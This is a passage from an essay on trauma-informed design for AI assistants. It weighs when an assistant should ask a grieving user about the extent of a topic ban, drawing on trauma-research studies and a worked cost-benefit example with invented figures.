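Practitioners of trauma-informed care, an approach to health and social services, try not to harm people again after a trauma. They give people choice and control, and avoid making them retell what happened without a good reason. Trauma-informed computing applies the same ideas to software. On this view, an assistant shouldn't ask a grieving user anything it doesn't need to know. This seems to contradict the finding that questions about trauma do little harm.

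Researchers often follow this guidance themselves, so the conflict is smaller than it appears. For *Exposure to wartime sexual violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, interviewers explained what the survey was about before starting. Respondents could skip sensitive items or stop at any time. They answered those items alone on a tablet, which then hid the answers from the interviewer. Interviewers also watched for signs of distress. The researchers had arranged for a psychologist, but no respondent needed a referral. DiLillo, who oversaw the meta-analysis, explains its results similarly, saying that participants in a well-run study are in a safe environment and can leave whenever they want.

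There is some evidence for each part of the guidance:

- **Choice.** *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents* describes how Chu and colleagues went over participants' rights with them, including whether they could say "pass" or stop without a "good reason". Only three of 186 judged taking part negatively.
- **Warning.** In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, a survey of students in Northern Ireland, participants did not find the questions too personal, whether or not they had experienced sexual trauma. The researchers think the clear description in their advertisements may have kept distress low.
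- **No needless retelling.** The women with PTSD found talking about the trauma far more distressing than filling in questionnaires about it.

This support is indirect because none of these studies compared people who could skip a question with people who couldn't. The low distress may have had other causes. The women did every part of the assessment, and talking may have upset them more because of the topics it covered. Still, a skip option takes a designer almost no work to add, so it would be worth including even if its effect were small.

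An assistant can easily give the same warning and option to skip, but it can't watch for distress as an interviewer does, so it has to let the person decline from the start.

### When a chatbot asks

Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo note that interviews seem to cause somewhat more distress than questionnaires, while people may disclose more to a computer than to an interviewer. It isn't obvious whether an assistant's question is more like an interview or a questionnaire, because an assistant is a computer but can also respond to an answer and ask for more, like an interviewer.

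In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) studied a chatbot that interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic the researchers chose partly because it was sensitive. They instructed the language model behind the chatbot to draw out "a concrete personal story". After each answer, a second check assessed whether the person had covered all the planned follow-up points, and if not, the chatbot could keep asking. Participants could skip any question or say that they had no relevant experience.

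The study confirmed that people tend to tell chatbots more than they need to. The researchers let some participants edit their transcripts afterwards, either freely or with AI suggestions for removing identifying details, such as replacing "18 years old" with "young adult". The suggestions reduced the personal information in the transcripts without making the answers less useful. People who edited freely sometimes added new personal details.

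The researchers evaluated privacy, answer quality and engagement, so their results don't show whether being questioned by a chatbot hurts. Job interviews are also much less painful to discuss than a death. But a chatbot built the same way, to check for missing details, would respond to "just don't mention her" by asking for more when the user has said all she wants to say. An assistant that asks about a ban should accept any answer, including none, and shouldn't ask why she wants the ban, just as players don't have to explain why they use an X-Card. If she mentions the illness anyway, the assistant could offer to store a vaguer version, as the editing tool did with people's ages.

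### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can compare the harm that an answer would prevent with the cost of getting it. It should ask when

n × p × r × L > c

where

- n is the number of borderline cases it expects while the ban lasts,
- p is the chance that its default reading of the ban is wrong about each one,
- r is the share of those errors that the user's answer would remove,
- L is the harm one error does, and
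- c is what the question costs her, in time and in upset.

No study supplies these values, so the numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. Leaving out something the user would have liked, such as the fact that her mother taught her a recipe, counts as one unit of harm, and an unwanted mention of her mother counts as nine.

Suppose that 20 borderline cases come up in a year, and the user would object to a mention in 12 and welcome it in eight. With a wide default, the assistant stays silent in all 20 and is wrong in eight, so p is 0.4. With a narrow default, it makes the mention in all 20 and is wrong in 12, so p is 0.6. Her answer would remove half the errors under either default. The question names her mother, so reading it does her nine units of harm, like any other unwanted mention. Answering it does her another six, so c is 15.

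In these cases, the wide default can only over-block, at one unit per error, and the narrow default can only under-block, at nine. A designer who ignored this difference might set L at five, halfway between one and nine. By the rule, the assistant should then ask under either default.

| Default | Harm prevented if L = 5 | Harm prevented with separate values | Worth asking at c = 15? |
|---|---|---|---|
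| Wide | 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 20 | 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 4 | No |
| Narrow | 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 30 | 20 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 9 = 54 | Yes |

Under the narrow default, the question prevents enough harm to make up for the distress it causes after six borderline cases, or within about four months. Under the wide default, this would take 75 cases, or nearly four years. If a default sometimes over-blocks and sometimes under-blocks, the designer can calculate the harm that asking prevents for each kind of error and add the two.

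Over-blocking can do considerable harm, though. Suppose one of the eight things the wide default wrongly withholds is a reminder about a deadline for the mother's estate, and missing it would do 30 units of harm. The average over-block then does about 4.6 units of harm and the user's answer prevents 18.5, so the question is worth asking. So an assistant with a wide default has much more reason to ask whether it should still help with practical matters than to ask about recipes.

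The value of r is suspect because upset people may not give full answers. *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of childhood maltreatment differ?* examined interviewers' notes on people who had been asked about abuse in childhood. The interviewers suspected that four people who had left something out had withheld it because it was too upsetting or uncomfortable to discuss. A grieving user might similarly say "yes, fine" to whatever ends the conversation soonest.

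An answer can also create errors, just as judging borderline pictures led people's filters to let through more unwanted ones. Under the wide default, the answer prevents four units of harm. If the assistant misunderstood it and made just one unwanted mention it would otherwise have withheld, that mention would cause nine units. Asking would then leave the user worse off even if the question itself did her no harm.

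### Letting her skip the question

An optional question is less of a burden on average because the people it would hurt most can leave it unanswered. They still have to read it, so the wording matters too.

Suppose that answering causes nine in ten users two units of harm and the tenth user 42, for the average of six used above. If the tenth user skips the question, the average harm from answering, across everyone asked, falls from six units to 1.8. The assistant loses a tenth of the answers, so they prevent a tenth less harm. The share of people who skip is invented, but it lies between the 6% and 12% who declined the optional trauma question in the two samples. Neutral wording, such as "Should I avoid related subjects too?", reduces the harm from reading the question from nine units to one in this example.

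| Question | Cost (c) | Harm prevented, wide default | Harm prevented, narrow default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names her mother, no skip option | 15 | 4 | 54 |
| Names her mother, can be skipped | 10.8 | 3.6 | 48.6 |
| Neutral wording, no skip option | 7 | 4 | 54 |
| Neutral wording, can be skipped | 2.8 | 3.6 | 48.6 |

The question is worth asking in any form if the default is narrow, but only if it is both neutrally worded and optional if the default is wide. With a narrow default, neutral wording increases the question's net benefit, but letting people skip the neutral question slightly lowers it, from 47 units to 45.8. Each person who skips avoids 42 units of harm but doesn't give an answer that would have prevented 54.

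Even these figures make the skip option look better than it is. The people who skip are probably also those whom an unwanted mention would hurt most, so losing their answers could reduce the benefit by more than a tenth. They will get the default unchanged, which is a strong reason to make it wide, since a narrow default would expose the most distressed users to the most mentions.

The option to skip the question also has to be obvious. A user who sees two answers and a text box may feel obliged to reply, even though she could type something else or close the chat. A "Skip" button the same size as the answers makes it clear that she can decline. If she uses it, the assistant shouldn't ask again the next day.

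### Asking now, later or never

When the user sets the ban, she is already thinking about her mother, so asking about its extent then may add little to what is on her mind. But the question keeps her on a subject she has just asked to leave. It may also be pointless, because with some bans no borderline case ever comes up.

Waiting for the first borderline case avoids those pointless questions, but by then she may be planning dinner and not thinking about her mother. Even "This may touch on something you asked me to leave out. Should I go on?" would remind her. In *Participants' perspectives of weekly telephonic mood monitoring in South Africa*, a participant whose first assessment included two questionnaires about trauma said, "all blocked memories came back. It was shocking." Another participant also recalled the past but called it a good conversation, so the effect varies from person to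 person.

If half of all bans never lead to a borderline case, waiting for one before asking halves the number of questions. Waiting then reduces total distress only if a later question causes less than twice as much distress as an immediate one. None of the studies compared the two, so designers have to guess. For a subject bound to come up soon, such as a mother whose estate the user is settling, waiting avoids almost no questions.

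The next table continues the example with 20 borderline cases and uses the neutral question that can be skipped. A later question is assumed to do three times as much harm as an immediate one. Each figure is the total expected harm over the year, including harm from the question and from the errors that remain.

| When the assistant asks | Wide default | Narrow default |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 7.2 | 62.2 |
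| At the first borderline case | 12.8 | 67.8 |
| Never | 8.0 | 108.0 |

Under the wide default, asking at once is only slightly better than never asking, and it would be worse if the question were a little more upsetting. Under the narrow default, never asking is by far the worst choice. The default matters far more than the timing, since a user with a wide default and no questions suffers about an eighth of the harm she would with a narrow default and a well-timed question. This depends on unwanted mentions being much worse than missing ones, which is plausible for a recent death but less so for a hobby the user has grown tired of.

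If the assistant reads the ban broadly by default, it can also wait without interrupting her. It leaves out any mention it is unsure about and asks about the ban's extent only if she starts talking about her mother. In the meantime, she misses a few recipe credits. Waiting would work poorly for the estate, because a deadline could pass before she mentions it, so the assistant should ask about practical help when she sets the ban.
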